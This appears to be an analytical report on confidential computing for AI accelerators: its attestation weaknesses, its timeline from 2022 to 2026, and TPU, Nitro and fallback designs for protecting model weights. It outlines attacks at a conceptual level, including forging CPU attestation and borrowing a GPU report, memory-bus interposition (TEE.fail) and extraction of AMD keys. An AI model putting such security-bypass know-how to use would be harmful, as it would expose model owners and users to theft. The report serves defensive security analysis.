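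The GPU's report does not fill the gap, because nothing in it ties the GPU to a particular CVM. The researchers presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. In their test with dstack, Phala's tool for running applications in TDX, a language-model interface passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

The same weakness would affect a model owner whose broker releases the decryption key after checking both reports. The broker would accept a forged CPU report and a genuine but borrowed GPU report, then send the key to the attacker. The attacker could then decrypt the weights without accessing HBM.

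A dishonest provider could extract the key from any suitable Intel machine, not just the server the customer is renting, and use it elsewhere. An outside attacker would have a harder time, because the customer would first have to connect to the attacker's machine.

#### An attack that needs no physical access

Locking the server room does not stop attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrated one on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors. The researchers gained control of the security processor that manages CVM keys, then extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

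This attack affects a narrower range of machines than TEE.fail, but its consequences for them may last longer. An update can close the route the researchers used but cannot change a secret that somebody has already copied from the chip. Customers with valuable models would be safer refusing Milan servers than relying on their reported firmware version.

### The vendors' replies

Intel said after TEE.fail that it still considered such physical attacks out of scope. Its spokesman told Goodin that stronger memory protection would significantly raise the cost of running servers, and that the company was still looking for a better balance. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats the attack as out of scope and announces no plans to mitigate it.

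NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. The point about physical controls is reasonable, but citing TDX is odd because it is one of the systems the attack had just defeated.

The replies also show that the companies' threat models conflict. NVIDIA's goals include stopping interposers on DDR memory, but the GPU doesn't control the CPU's memory. NVIDIA has to rely on Intel and AMD for this protection, and both say they don't offer it. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's document would expect the system to stop TEE.fail.

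Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that the vendors exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". This exclusion is easier to defend when a large cloud provider runs the server than when a stranger does. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that Intel and AMD designed server TEEs for data centers whose operators provide the physical security. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

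Rezabek (2026) describes an arrangement that fits this evidence better than NVIDIA's marketing does. The customer trusts the cloud provider to keep the hardware physically intact but not with anything that software can read. This arrangement protects against hacked hypervisors and administrators who abuse their access, which are probably more common threats than a technician with an interposer. But it doesn't protect against a provider that attacks its own servers, whether by choice or on a government's orders.

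Customers can at least check where their server is. After TEE.fail, some services began to verify that a machine was in a known cloud data center, or to accept only listed CPUs in secure locations. *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organization vouch for the machine. These measures would stop a stranger with a stolen key if the location check doesn't depend on that key. They would protect much less against the organization that runs the data center.

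### RAND's Security Level 4

In May 2024 the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sets out five levels of security for AI developers. A developer at Security Level 4 should be able to stop most standard operations by the most capable state hacking groups. RAND's requirements at that level include confidential computing that resists physical attack.

No current Hopper or Blackwell system has been shown to meet that requirement:

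| GPU | Weak points for a physical attacker |
|---|---|
| H100 and H200, CC mode | Plaintext HBM inside the package; the CPU's memory |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | The same, plus plaintext NVLink traffic |
| B200 | HBM that is probably in plaintext; the CPU's memory |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | The CPU's memory |

The HBM entries are debatable, since nobody has shown a practical way to read HBM in a working GPU. The protection fails more clearly for the CPU's memory. Every system in the table depends on an Intel or AMD processor, and the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000, which a state could easily afford. Even without TEE.fail, NVIDIA's exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks would be a problem, because Level 4 concerns attackers who could attempt them.

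Vera Rubin might do better, because it replaces the Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA's own and reportedly encrypts every bus. But encrypting the memory bus did not protect Intel's or AMD's processors. NVIDIA would have to show that Vera's encryption does not repeat ciphertexts as theirs does, and that the GPU's attestation report is tied to the CVM using it.

Until then, a developer aiming for Level 4 has to protect the hardware from physical attacks itself. It could run the model in a building it controls, restrict and record access to the servers, and release the weights only to specific CPUs it has installed there. Confidential computing would still limit what a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator could take, but it could not replace physical security.

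## When GPU confidential computing became feasible

Confidential computing on GPUs "only became possible in 2023", according to elsiejang1. Whether that date is right depends on what "possible" means. It could mean any of five things, which happened over about four years:

- A chip with the necessary hardware exists.
- People outside the manufacturer can try it.
- The manufacturer supports it for real data.
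- It can protect a large model that runs on several GPUs.
- Large services rely on it.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | NVIDIA announces the H100 | Announcement |
| July 2023 | Outsiders can run protected jobs on one H100 | Private preview |
| April 25, 2024 | NVIDIA announces support for one H100 per CVM | General availability |
| September 24, 2024 | Azure offers CVMs with one H100 | General availability in two regions |
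| April 23, 2025 | NVIDIA announces support for eight H100s or H200s in one CVM | General availability |
| August 2025 | NVIDIA supports one B200 per CVM | Released |
| April 2026 | Google Cloud offers CVMs with the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Preview |
| June 2026 | Asad and Grunseid publish tests of eight protected B200s | Working outside NVIDIA |
| June 2026 | NVIDIA says Apple will use its protected GPUs on Google Cloud | Extent of use unclear |
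| September 16, 2026 | Cohere opens an encrypted tier of its model service | In service |
| October 21, 2026 | NVIDIA introduces Confidential Bare Metal | Launched |

### The hardware came before the software

If feasibility requires only suitable hardware, GPU confidential computing became feasible in 2022, when NVIDIA announced the H100. The chip's design included the firewalls and encryption circuits that CC mode needs. Graphcore's GC200 also contained encryption engines by then, but the controller that managed its protected jobs was not on sale.

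The H100 also built on several years of smaller changes. Nertney traces them back to the V100, which checked that nobody had altered its firmware. The T4 encrypted its firmware to make flaws harder to find, and the Ampere generation added a separate microcontroller that could reject revoked firmware. Some Azure customers had also tried Ampere Protected Memory, which offered partial protection.

NVIDIA released the H100 before the firmware and driver it needed to run protected jobs. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explained confidential computing (CC) mode at an NVIDIA conference in March 2023, but outsiders could not use it until four months later.

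### What outsiders could do in 2023

NVIDIA dates the private preview to July 2023, when customers could get access through LaunchPad, its hardware trial service. *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* (McDowell, 2024) gives August, which may refer to NVIDIA's main technical article about the feature. *Confidential Compute*, NVIDIA's list of its posts, dates that article to August 3.

The preview software supported only one H100 and used a single session key, according to NVIDIA's *nvTrust*, the collection of tools that came with it. AES-GCM can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with one key, so a customer who reached the limit had to restart the virtual machine to get a new key and then reload the model.

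NVIDIA advised against using the preview for secrets. In the accompanying white paper, Nertney warned that early releases might not support everything the paper described, and said developers should use them for "representative data and code only" until general access. In 2023, a hospital following this advice could test the system with invented patient records but not real ones.

The CPU was another obstacle, because Intel still offered TDX only to selected customers. An early version of NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* lists only one validated snapshot of Intel's TDX software, labeled as from the fifteenth week of 2023, and attributes this limit to the "nascency" of the market.

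### Support for real data in 2024

The first general release dates from February 2024, and NVIDIA announced it on April 25. It was faster than the preview and had a more secure driver. Nertney's warning no longer applied, so customers could use real data with NVIDIA's support.

Confidential computing on the H100 still required particular servers. NVIDIA supported two generations of AMD processors and one of Intel's, and the operating systems it listed needed modified Linux kernels. A company that already owned H100s might have had to replace its CPUs before turning the protection on.

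Azure's confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs became generally available on September 24, 2024, five months after NVIDIA's announcement (Hande, 2024, *General Availability*). Su, in *NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Microsoft Azure Confidential Virtual Machines*, calls Azure the first cloud provider to offer them. Each machine had one GPU, 40 virtual CPU cores and 320 GB of system memory, and customers could rent one in the eastern United States or western Europe.

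Microsoft recommended the machines for small and medium-sized models, such as the speech-recognition model Whisper, the image generator Stable Diffusion and Llama 2. That was realistic, since the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, doesn't fit on one H100 at two bytes per parameter.

The customers Hande quotes mostly describe tests and plans. OpenAI's head of security, Matthew Knight, wrote that the company had helped "validate and test" the protection with Whisper. The Royal Bank of Canada looked forward to using the machines for sensitive customer data. Cyborg, which makes encrypted search software, was waiting for general availability to launch a production service. These statements come from a launch announcement, so Microsoft would have had good reason to say so if more of the customers already depended on the machines.

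### Models that need several GPUs

NVIDIA announced confidential computing support for eight-GPU Hopper servers in April 2025, almost exactly a year after announcing it for a single H100. This was the first NVIDIA-supported way to run a model too large for one GPU on protected hardware.

However, this was Protected PCIe mode, which leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. April 2025 is therefore the feasibility date for owners who mainly fear a hacked hypervisor, but those who also fear a physical probe inside the server had to wait for Blackwell.

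Blackwell then went through the same stages as Hopper. NVIDIA announced it in March 2024, according to elsiejang1. Like the H100's 2023 preview, NVIDIA's August 2025 release still supported only one GPU per CVM and could not replace session keys during use. Protected eight-GPU servers were working outside NVIDIA by June 2026.

Large cloud companies were slow to offer Blackwell's protections too. At Google's Cloud Next conference in April 2026, NVIDIA described a preview of CVMs with the RTX PRO 6000 as the first confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs in the cloud. That was two years after NVIDIA announced Blackwell, and the preview did not include the B200, which companies use for the largest models.

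NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* still limits support to specific combinations of server, processor, GPU and firmware, and warns that support "changes quickly".

### Why demand grew

NVIDIA announced the H100 eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so demand from AI companies does not explain why the chip had these protections. That demand is more likely to have influenced the multi-GPU products that followed.

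#### OpenAI's request in May 2024

On May 3, 2024, eight days after NVIDIA announced general availability, OpenAI made one of the clearest requests for the technology in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It proposed six security measures, the first of which was to extend trusted computing from CPUs to accelerators. OpenAI argued that a model's weights are difficult to protect because they have to be online to be useful. The weights behind ChatGPT, for example, cannot be kept on a machine that never connects to the internet, as some valuable cryptographic keys can.

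OpenAI wanted three things from the hardware:

- GPUs that can prove they are genuine and unaltered.
- Weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU.
- Weights and users' data encrypted for particular GPUs, so that no other GPU can decrypt them.

The H100 provided the first of these but did not fully provide the other two, because the CVM decrypts the weights and users' data before they reach the GPU. OpenAI was asking for a design that relied less on the CPU, which would also have reduced the damage from later attacks on CPU memory.

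OpenAI wrote that early versions of GPU confidential computing were "just hitting the market", that the technology was "still nascent", and that many language models would need more investment in hardware and software. In a report published the same month, RAND similarly warned that the technology might not be "production-ready". RAND may have written that before NVIDIA's general release, but OpenAI's statement came after it.

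elsiejang1 notes that Google DeepMind also included TPUs with confidential computing in the highest security level of its safety framework that May. So within a few weeks, two leading AI developers and an influential research organization had all treated protected accelerators as something AI companies would need.

#### Weights on other companies' machines

AI developers also began to run their models in more places. By November 2025, Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a weakness at any of the three could expose its models. The US government was encouraging companies to export complete AI systems, including data centers in partner countries. elsiejang1 points out that local employees or governments might pose a greater threat in those countries.

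Some customers want to run the model on their own premises so that their data can stay there. The developer then has to hand its weights to a company that might copy them. NVIDIA has published a reference design in which the developer keeps control of the weights and the customer keeps control of the data. On its product page, NVIDIA cites an arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI that runs SpaceXAI's models on protected Blackwell GPUs in customers' own buildings.

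#### Customers who distrust the AI company

Users also worry about what AI companies do with their data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit. OpenAI responded with a long-term plan for encryption that would keep conversations private even from the company.

*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes similar concerns among businesses. NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September 2026 after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. NVIDIA moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from proprietary cybersecurity work.

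A protected GPU would not settle such a dispute by itself, because the AI company's own software inside the CVM could still record every prompt. Customers also need attestation of code that they or an auditor can inspect.

### Who was using it in 2026

Cohere is trying to provide that evidence. Since September 16, customers of its Model Vault service have been able to choose an encrypted tier that combines a CVM with NVIDIA GPUs in CC mode, at no extra charge. Cohere says that neither its staff nor the cloud provider can read the data, and that each answer comes with an attestation report. It also plans to publish its model-serving software so auditors can check that the software doesn't keep logs.

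This offers customers more than a promise not to look at their data, but they cannot yet verify all of it. Until Cohere publishes the software, a matching measurement shows only that the system is running the version Cohere approved. Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens for every request or only when the machine starts.

Apple could become a much larger user. Its Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple is expanding it from its own data centers to Google Cloud, where it will use Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing to run models that Apple and Google built together. NVIDIA announced this during Apple's developer conference in June 2026.

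The announcement leaves the extent of that use unclear. NVIDIA writes that the GPUs "are now used" in Private Cloud Compute, but also that they "will support" Apple's models. Some protected GPUs were probably running by June while the new features were still to come. NVIDIA doesn't say how many GPUs are in use or how many requests they handle. This is also the supplier's account rather than Apple's.

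Google also uses the technology to place its Gemini models on customers' premises, but NVIDIA described that service as a preview in April.

#### Confidential Bare Metal

NVIDIA's October product is for AI developers that rent whole servers. The company's headline describes it as "Enabling Frontier Model Builders to Securely Scale Across Global Infrastructure". It differs from a CVM mainly in who controls the host:

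| | CVM | Confidential Bare Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the host's operating system | Usually the cloud provider | The customer |
| What keeps the provider out | The CPU isolates the CVM from the provider's hypervisor | The provider gives up control of the host, and the customer verifies the machine |
| Can the host's administrators read the data? | No | Yes, so the customer has to trust its own |

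The bare-metal version suits an AI company that wants to hide its weights from a data center's owner but trusts its own engineers. It is less suitable for hiding users' prompts from the AI company, because NVIDIA treats the host software and administrators of the tenant, here the AI company, as trusted.

Sina reports that Cohere intends to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault. If Cohere ran the host, NVIDIA's design would require trusting Cohere's administrators. Cohere would then need another layer of protection, such as CVMs on top of the bare-metal host, to keep promising that its own staff cannot read prompts.

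The launch also partly settles whether Grace Blackwell racks support confidential computing. Sina lists them among the newly supported systems, along with two eight-GPU Rubin servers, and reports that Google Cloud is extending support to its GB300 machines. The bare-metal design may have made this possible, because it does not depend on a CVM and Grace processors have neither TDX nor SEV.

#### How much use there is

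No independent count of GPUs running in CC mode seems to be public. ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Expands from CPUs to GPUs, Containers, and Agentic AI* concludes that confidential AI is "moving beyond niche deployment". The products launched in 2026 support this conclusion, but it doesn't show what share of AI work runs on protected GPUs.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* goes further and states that Apple, Google and Meta all have private AI clouds in production. That doesn't measure GPU confidential computing either, since a company can build such a service on other chips, as Apple did before it turned to NVIDIA.

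Confidential computing has not become universal, although the NVIDIA engineers who built the company's GPU confidential computing feature predicted in 2023 that all computing would be confidential within "a few years' time", as elsiejang1 recounts. In 2026, a large cloud company's protected Blackwell machines were still in preview, and suppliers were announcing individual customers by name.

### Choosing between 2023, 2024 and 2025

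For a history of the technology, 2023 is a reasonable date for when GPU confidential computing became feasible. Before July of that year, customers could not, at any price, run a GPU job with both its code and its data protected. Afterward they could, and the remaining improvements needed were mostly in software. NVIDIA also dates the initial release to 2023.

The year 2023 is a poor choice of date for judging what companies should have done. Although GPU confidential computing became possible that year, AI developers had good reasons not to protect their weights with it. The manufacturer advised against using real data, the software supported only one GPU, and the largest models needed several.

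For most organizations, 2024 is the better date for when GPU confidential computing became feasible, because that was the year NVIDIA first supported using it to protect real secrets. By the end of September, a bank or hospital with a modest model could rent a protected H100 without assembling a compatible server.

For developers of the largest models, GPU confidential computing became feasible in April 2025 if they trusted the connections inside the server, and probably in 2026 if they did not. Training a model across thousands of servers is still not feasible, because protected GPUs cannot yet exchange data over a network without sending it through the CPUs.

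## Accelerators without a protected environment of their own

When elsiejang1 surveyed the accelerators behind American AI models in early 2026, NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to be the only ones with on-chip confidential computing. That changed on November 9, 2026, when Google announced a protected TPU system, the TPU 8tx. It arrives in 2027, according to Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026). Other makers offer some of the same protection, but their descriptions often make it hard to tell how much.

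### What counts as native support

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say an accelerator has native support if the chip itself provides isolation, encryption and attestation. Such a chip keeps confidential data in memory the host cannot read. It receives that data encrypted, decrypts it internally and encrypts the results before sending them out. It also signs evidence of what it is running and turns off debugging and measurement features during the job.

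The host CPU needs a TEE only if it handles plaintext. In Graphcore's ITX, only the accelerator can use the decryption key, so the host passes along ciphertext and doesn't need a TEE. With the H100, the host also handles plaintext, so the CPU needs a TEE too.

Several features sound like a protected environment but are weaker. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting firmware that its maker hasn't signed. But the signed firmware on an ordinary accelerator lets the host read the chip's memory, so secure boot alone doesn't protect a model. A protected host CPU keeps data safe only until the CVM sends it to the accelerator. A cloud provider's own isolation can keep its staff away from customers' data, but the provider designs, runs and updates that isolation itself.

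When an accelerator has native support for confidential computing, an attacker who controls the hypervisor can't read the weights from the accelerator's memory, and a remote customer can verify that the protection is on.

elsiejang1 instead emphasizes that Google's and Amazon's chips lack memory encryption. That is a poor test, because the H100 would fail it too: its HBM holds plaintext behind firewalls.

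### Which accelerators had it in late 2026

| Accelerator | Protection on the chip | What a customer can verify | Native support | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, H200, B200 and B300 | Isolation and encrypted transfer | Signed reports from the GPU | Yes | 2026 |
| Google TPU 8tx | Isolation and encrypted transfer, according to AMD | Unpublished | Announced for 2027 | November 2026 |
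| Earlier Google TPUs | Root of trust and secure boot on TPUv7 | Little; Google checks the evidence internally | None documented | Early 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | None documented | Software on the host, through AWS | None documented | Early 2026 |
| AMD Instinct | Unclear; reported to work with SEV-TIO | Unclear | Unconfirmed | Early 2026 |
| Intel's accelerators | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |
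| Microsoft Maia | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| Huawei Ascend | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |

elsiejang1's notes discuss AMD, Google and Amazon but not Intel, Microsoft or Huawei. The general finding that only NVIDIA had native support is therefore thin evidence about those three.

### AMD's SEV-TIO

SEV-TIO is AMD's CPU-side support for TDISP, the standard for admitting a PCIe device into a CVM's trust boundary. AMD (2024) lists "Trusted I/O for Confidential Computing" as a feature of its fifth-generation EPYC processors.

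A GPU must support TDISP to work with SEV-TIO. According to elsiejang1, AMD's Instinct GPUs can work with SEV-TIO, but a list of CPU features doesn't show that any Instinct GPU supports TDISP.

elsiejang1 also treats SEV-TIO as an example of the fallback that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe for accelerators without native support. That undersells it. In the fallback, data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, while SEV-TIO encrypts the link and requires the device to identify itself.

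elsiejang1 is right that a secure link isn't enough. A customer also needs to know whether other GPUs can read the protected memory over direct links, whether debugging is off, and whether the GPU erases its memory before the next job. A GPU that meets all of TDISP's requirements and handles these points would have native support in all but name.

Another of elsiejang1's objections is that SEV-TIO depends on the CPU's TEE, which researchers have attacked. The H100 has the same weakness, though, because its driver runs inside a CVM.

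### Private AI Compute on Google's TPUs

Google was using TPUs for private data a year before it announced the 8tx. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on requests too demanding for a phone. Google says that nobody except the user, not even Google, can see the data.

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed the system for the security company NCC Group, which Google had hired. A request goes through it as follows:

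1. The phone sends the request through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Google. An anonymous token shows that the phone may use the service without identifying its owner.

2. The phone opens an encrypted session with a frontend server, which runs inside a CVM on an AMD processor.

3. The frontend passes the request to a second protected server, which chooses a TPU machine. The servers check one another's credentials before they exchange data.

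4. The TPU runs the model. Another protected server filters the answer, and the answer returns to the phone.

Google calls its TPU machines a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE", but it doesn't say that the TPU has a TEE. The machines run only approved software, and administrators cannot open a command shell on them, even in an emergency. Google built the platform on security hardware that it added with Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU.

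This wording fits a Google representative's statement at an October 2025 workshop, a month before the launch, that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip. Private AI Compute seems to get its protection from the whole machine and from Google's control over the software, rather than from a boundary inside the TPU that an outsider can check.

#### Who checks the evidence

The phone relies on Google to verify the hardware reports from Google's servers rather than verifying them itself. It encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for a frontend server with a valid token. Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

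Anderson and colleagues concluded that users get strong protection from malicious insiders, such as a rogue administrator, but not from Google acting as a whole. Google could have Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified frontend that copies users' data. The reviewers considered this power unavoidable, because Google also designs the TPUs and could design them to leak data.

Customers always have to trust the chip's maker, but designing and shipping a chip with a secret channel takes years, while issuing a false token could take Google minutes. If phones checked the hardware evidence themselves, a false token would no longer work. Google already publishes fingerprints of the software its servers run and plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence, which would make a secret change riskier.

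The review took 100 person-days and covered the TPU platform's architecture, but it left out the AMD-based CVMs. The reviewers found that timing patterns in the relay might identify some users. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users at once hides the pattern.

Google's cloud customers can't rent a protected TPU through Private AI Compute. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, June 2026) summarizes Google Cloud's confidential computing products, and the only accelerators it names are NVIDIA's. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also uses NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud, along with Intel TDX (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple may have had several reasons for that choice, but it needed a system that outsiders could inspect, and TPUs did not offer one.

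### The TPU 8tx

According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the new 8tx system combines fifth-generation EPYC host processors with an existing chip, the TPU 8t, which Google introduced in April 2026. In *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026), AMD calls the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing.

AMD describes all three parts of native support for TPUs. The CPU's SEV technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and hardware isolates them while the TPU processes them.

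That sequence closely resembles TDISP, so the 8tx may use SEV-TIO, although TechRadar mentions neither. Direct access to protected memory would also avoid the bounce buffers that slow NVIDIA's GPUs. Google claims a "near-zero performance penalty", which is plausible for such a design, but there are no independent measurements yet.

Important security details remain unpublished:

- AMD doesn't say whether "in transit" includes the links between TPUs or only the link to the host.
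- Customers might receive the TPU's signed evidence, or only the CPU's word that the TPU passed.
- Slashdot describes encryption "at the chip level", while AMD describes isolation during computation. The HBM could therefore hold plaintext, as it does in the H100.

According to Google's documentation, customers still could not attach TPUs to its Confidential VMs in November. The 8tx is due in 2027, so this makes sense, but it means the chip is at roughly the stage the H100 had reached in 2022.

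#### A protected TPU in somebody else's building

Google plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centers. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, argued that the 8tx's protection lowers the risk that physical operators could access sensitive data, even in other companies' facilities.

The choice of CPU weakens that argument. Fifth-generation EPYC processors use AMD's Zen 5 cores and DDR5 memory, a combination that the TEE.fail attack broke. The owner of the building would have plenty of time to try the attack. Google may have added defenses that it hasn't described, but until it describes them, a model's owner should assume that the 8tx protects against a data center's software and staff accounts better than against its technicians.

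### The fallback: a protected CPU and a locked-down accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe what a developer can do when the accelerator has no native support. The CPU's TEE decrypts the data and sends it to the accelerator in plaintext, and other controls keep everyone else away from the accelerator. Combined with the paper's general design for handling keys, the fallback works like this:

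1. The host starts a protected program on the CPU and gives it the encrypted weights. The program gets the model's key by passing attestation, just as a CVM with an NVIDIA GPU does.

2. CPU hardware or the hypervisor restricts the accelerator to the protected program. It can do this by letting only certain CPU cores reach the device.

3. The program turns off the accelerator's debugging and monitoring features and turns on any isolation it has.

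4. The program decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator, followed by each user's prompt. From here on, all of it is in plaintext.

5. The accelerator computes the answer and writes it to memory that only the protected program can read. The program encrypts it for the user.

The paper suggests one-way memory for steps 4 and 5. The CPU can write inputs into a region of the accelerator's memory but can't read them back, and the accelerator can write answers into the TEE but can't read anything else there. This would stop hostile software on the CPU from simply reading the weights.

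#### What the customer has to trust

The authors admit that the fallback "is not airtight". Data travels unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator, which exposes it to some attacks, including certain side channels. They say a secure version needs memory encryption, isolation inside the accelerator and a way to turn off its debugging features. An accelerator with all of these is already close to native support, so the fallback is least useful for accelerators that lack them, even though they need it most.

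The customer has to trust the CPU's TEE, the accelerator and its firmware, the wiring between them, and whatever enforces step 2. If the hypervisor enforces it, an attacker who takes over the hypervisor can undo the restriction. A probe on the PCIe link or a fake accelerator could also capture the weights.

The paper's simpler version, in which the whole virtual machine is the TEE, works only if the customer trusts the hypervisor or the hardware supports something like SEV-TIO. The paper counts the accelerator as "by definition" inside the protected boundary, but on an ordinary SEV-SNP or TDX server, the accelerator's data has to pass through shared memory, where the hypervisor can read it.

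Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company aims to show that data is readable only within servers that can "prove themselves trustworthy". In the fallback design, where the accelerator has no protected environment of its own, only the CPU can provide that proof.

### Why AWS Nitro may be enough for some customers

Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software that run virtual machines on AWS, is designed so that no AWS operator can access a customer's data. Amazon includes this guarantee in its service terms, and NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. AWS can also attest that a machine is running the expected software before a customer releases the key that decrypts a model's weights.

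Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's protected compartments within a virtual machine, have historically run only on the CPU. Customers who use Trainium or Inferentia therefore depend on the underlying Nitro System to prevent others from accessing the chip.

AWS's isolation is probably sufficient for many customers. It protects them from rogue AWS employees and other tenants without the slowdown of encrypted transfers. TEE.fail showed that customers with protected NVIDIA GPUs also have to trust the cloud provider not to attack the server physically.

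Nitro's hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base, so a serious bug in it could expose the weights on a Trainium chip, whereas the same bug would give an attacker ciphertext on an H100 in CC mode. Nitro also offers little protection against Amazon acting as a company, for example under a government order, because Amazon designs Nitro and signs its updates. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders struggle to verify a provider's restrictions on its operators, although they count the NCC Group review in Nitro's favor.

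Even perfect operator isolation wouldn't stop attacks through the customer's own account. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker takes over an AI company's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and changes the key service's policy to allow decryption. A protected accelerator wouldn't prevent this either. The company would have to keep the key somewhere its cloud administrators can't reconfigure.

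### What still stands in the way

#### Design cycles

NVIDIA needed about four years to go from research to a working preview. Google's 8tx appeared only seven months after the TPU 8t, but it reuses the 8t's silicon. Either the 8t already contained the necessary security circuits, or the host processor handles much of the protection. A maker whose current chip lacks those circuits would have to wait for a new generation of the chip.

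The host CPU can also delay support for confidential computing. Google pairs the TPU 8t with Axion, its own Arm-based server processor, but chose AMD for the 8tx and hasn't explained why. TechRadar points out that all of Google's Confidential VMs run on AMD or Intel processors, so using Axion would have meant building and testing a new chain of trust first.

#### Thousands of linked chips

Google (2026) says that the TPU 8t scales up to 9,600 chips. That is about 133 times as many as in a Vera Rubin rack, the largest group of GPUs that NVIDIA has announced as one protected system. The link encryption and identity checks that a group of GPUs needs would have to cover all 9,600 TPU chips.

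A small protected group is still useful because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Google markets the 8tx for fine-tuning, distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) and training agents on private data, none of which necessarily requires thousands of chips.

#### Identity that outsiders can check

Other companies operate NVIDIA's GPUs, so NVIDIA built public services that let customers check the GPUs' attestation reports.

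Google already has much of the technology needed. In Private AI Compute, servers have factory-installed keys linked to Google's Titan security chip. But Google checks the servers against internal reference values, so outsiders can't repeat the check. Google would have to publish the evidence needed to do so for the 8tx to protect data from Google as well as from the owner of the building that houses it.

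#### Demand when one company owns the chip and the cloud

NVIDIA sells GPUs to cloud companies whose customers may not trust them, so protecting customers' data from the cloud operator makes the GPUs more valuable. Google and Amazon mostly operate their own chips, so they would be paying to block their own access to customers' data. They can already offer customers a contract and an internal access policy instead.

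This is changing for TPUs. Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that nearly 100 customers use them and that Google recently began letting customers install them in their own data centers. Oracle also plans to offer TPUs on its cloud. Once other companies operate the chips, Google has the same reason as NVIDIA to protect what runs on them, including its own Gemini models. That probably explains the 8tx better than a sudden rise in requests does, though Google hasn't given its reasons.

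#### Standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers hardware security for cloud servers in a series of reports called IR 8320. According to elsiejang1, the newest report covers TEEs for CPUs and virtual machines, and none of the reports covers accelerators. NIST last updated this guidance in February 2023, five months before outsiders could try a protected H100.

The lack of a common definition hasn't stopped engineers, who already have TDISP, but it matters more to buyers. A "hardened" platform, a "confidential" TPU and a GPU in CC mode can look equivalent in a contract. elsiejang1 points to the US program for exporting complete AI systems, which requires security measures but doesn't specify any for the hardware. A NIST definition of native support would give officials something specific to ask for, even if it didn't make any chip more secure.

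### Running one model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Each deployment needs a copy of the weights, and an attacker has to steal only one of them. If a developer puts 90% of its copies on protected GPUs and the rest on accelerators whose memory the host can read, an attacker who can choose the target will go after the remaining 10%, so protecting the other machines adds little security.

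The developer could keep its most valuable model on protected hardware and run smaller ones elsewhere. elsiejang1 considers this possible but expects it to get harder as companies use more kinds of chip. The developer also couldn't move that model to whichever chips are cheapest or available that day.

Alternatively, the developer could accept different protections for different threats. It might run a model on Trainium under Nitro in Amazon's own data centers, where it trusts the physical security, but require native support in a partner's building abroad. This seems sensible as long as the developer decides in advance which fleets can have weaker protection.

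Key management gets more complicated either way. The service that releases the model's key has to verify each platform's attestation reports, and a mistake in checking any of them could release the key to an attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against using one key for too many copies of the model. They also warn that if the service still accepts an old software version with a known flaw, an attacker can run that version and request the key. With four kinds of chip, the developer must keep four lists of approved versions up to date.

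#### Google DeepMind's 2024 security level

The hardware gap affected Google DeepMind's own plans, because its May 2024 safety framework included protected TPUs in its highest security level. According to elsiejang1, that level roughly matches RAND's Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. It requires model weights to be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally", meaning that even several employees acting together couldn't get them.

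No such TPU was available to buy or rent when DeepMind wrote this. Google announced one 30 months later, and customers won't be able to use it until 2027 at the earliest. If a model had needed the highest level in the meantime, DeepMind would have had to use other hardware, find a substitute for the missing protection, or hold the model back.

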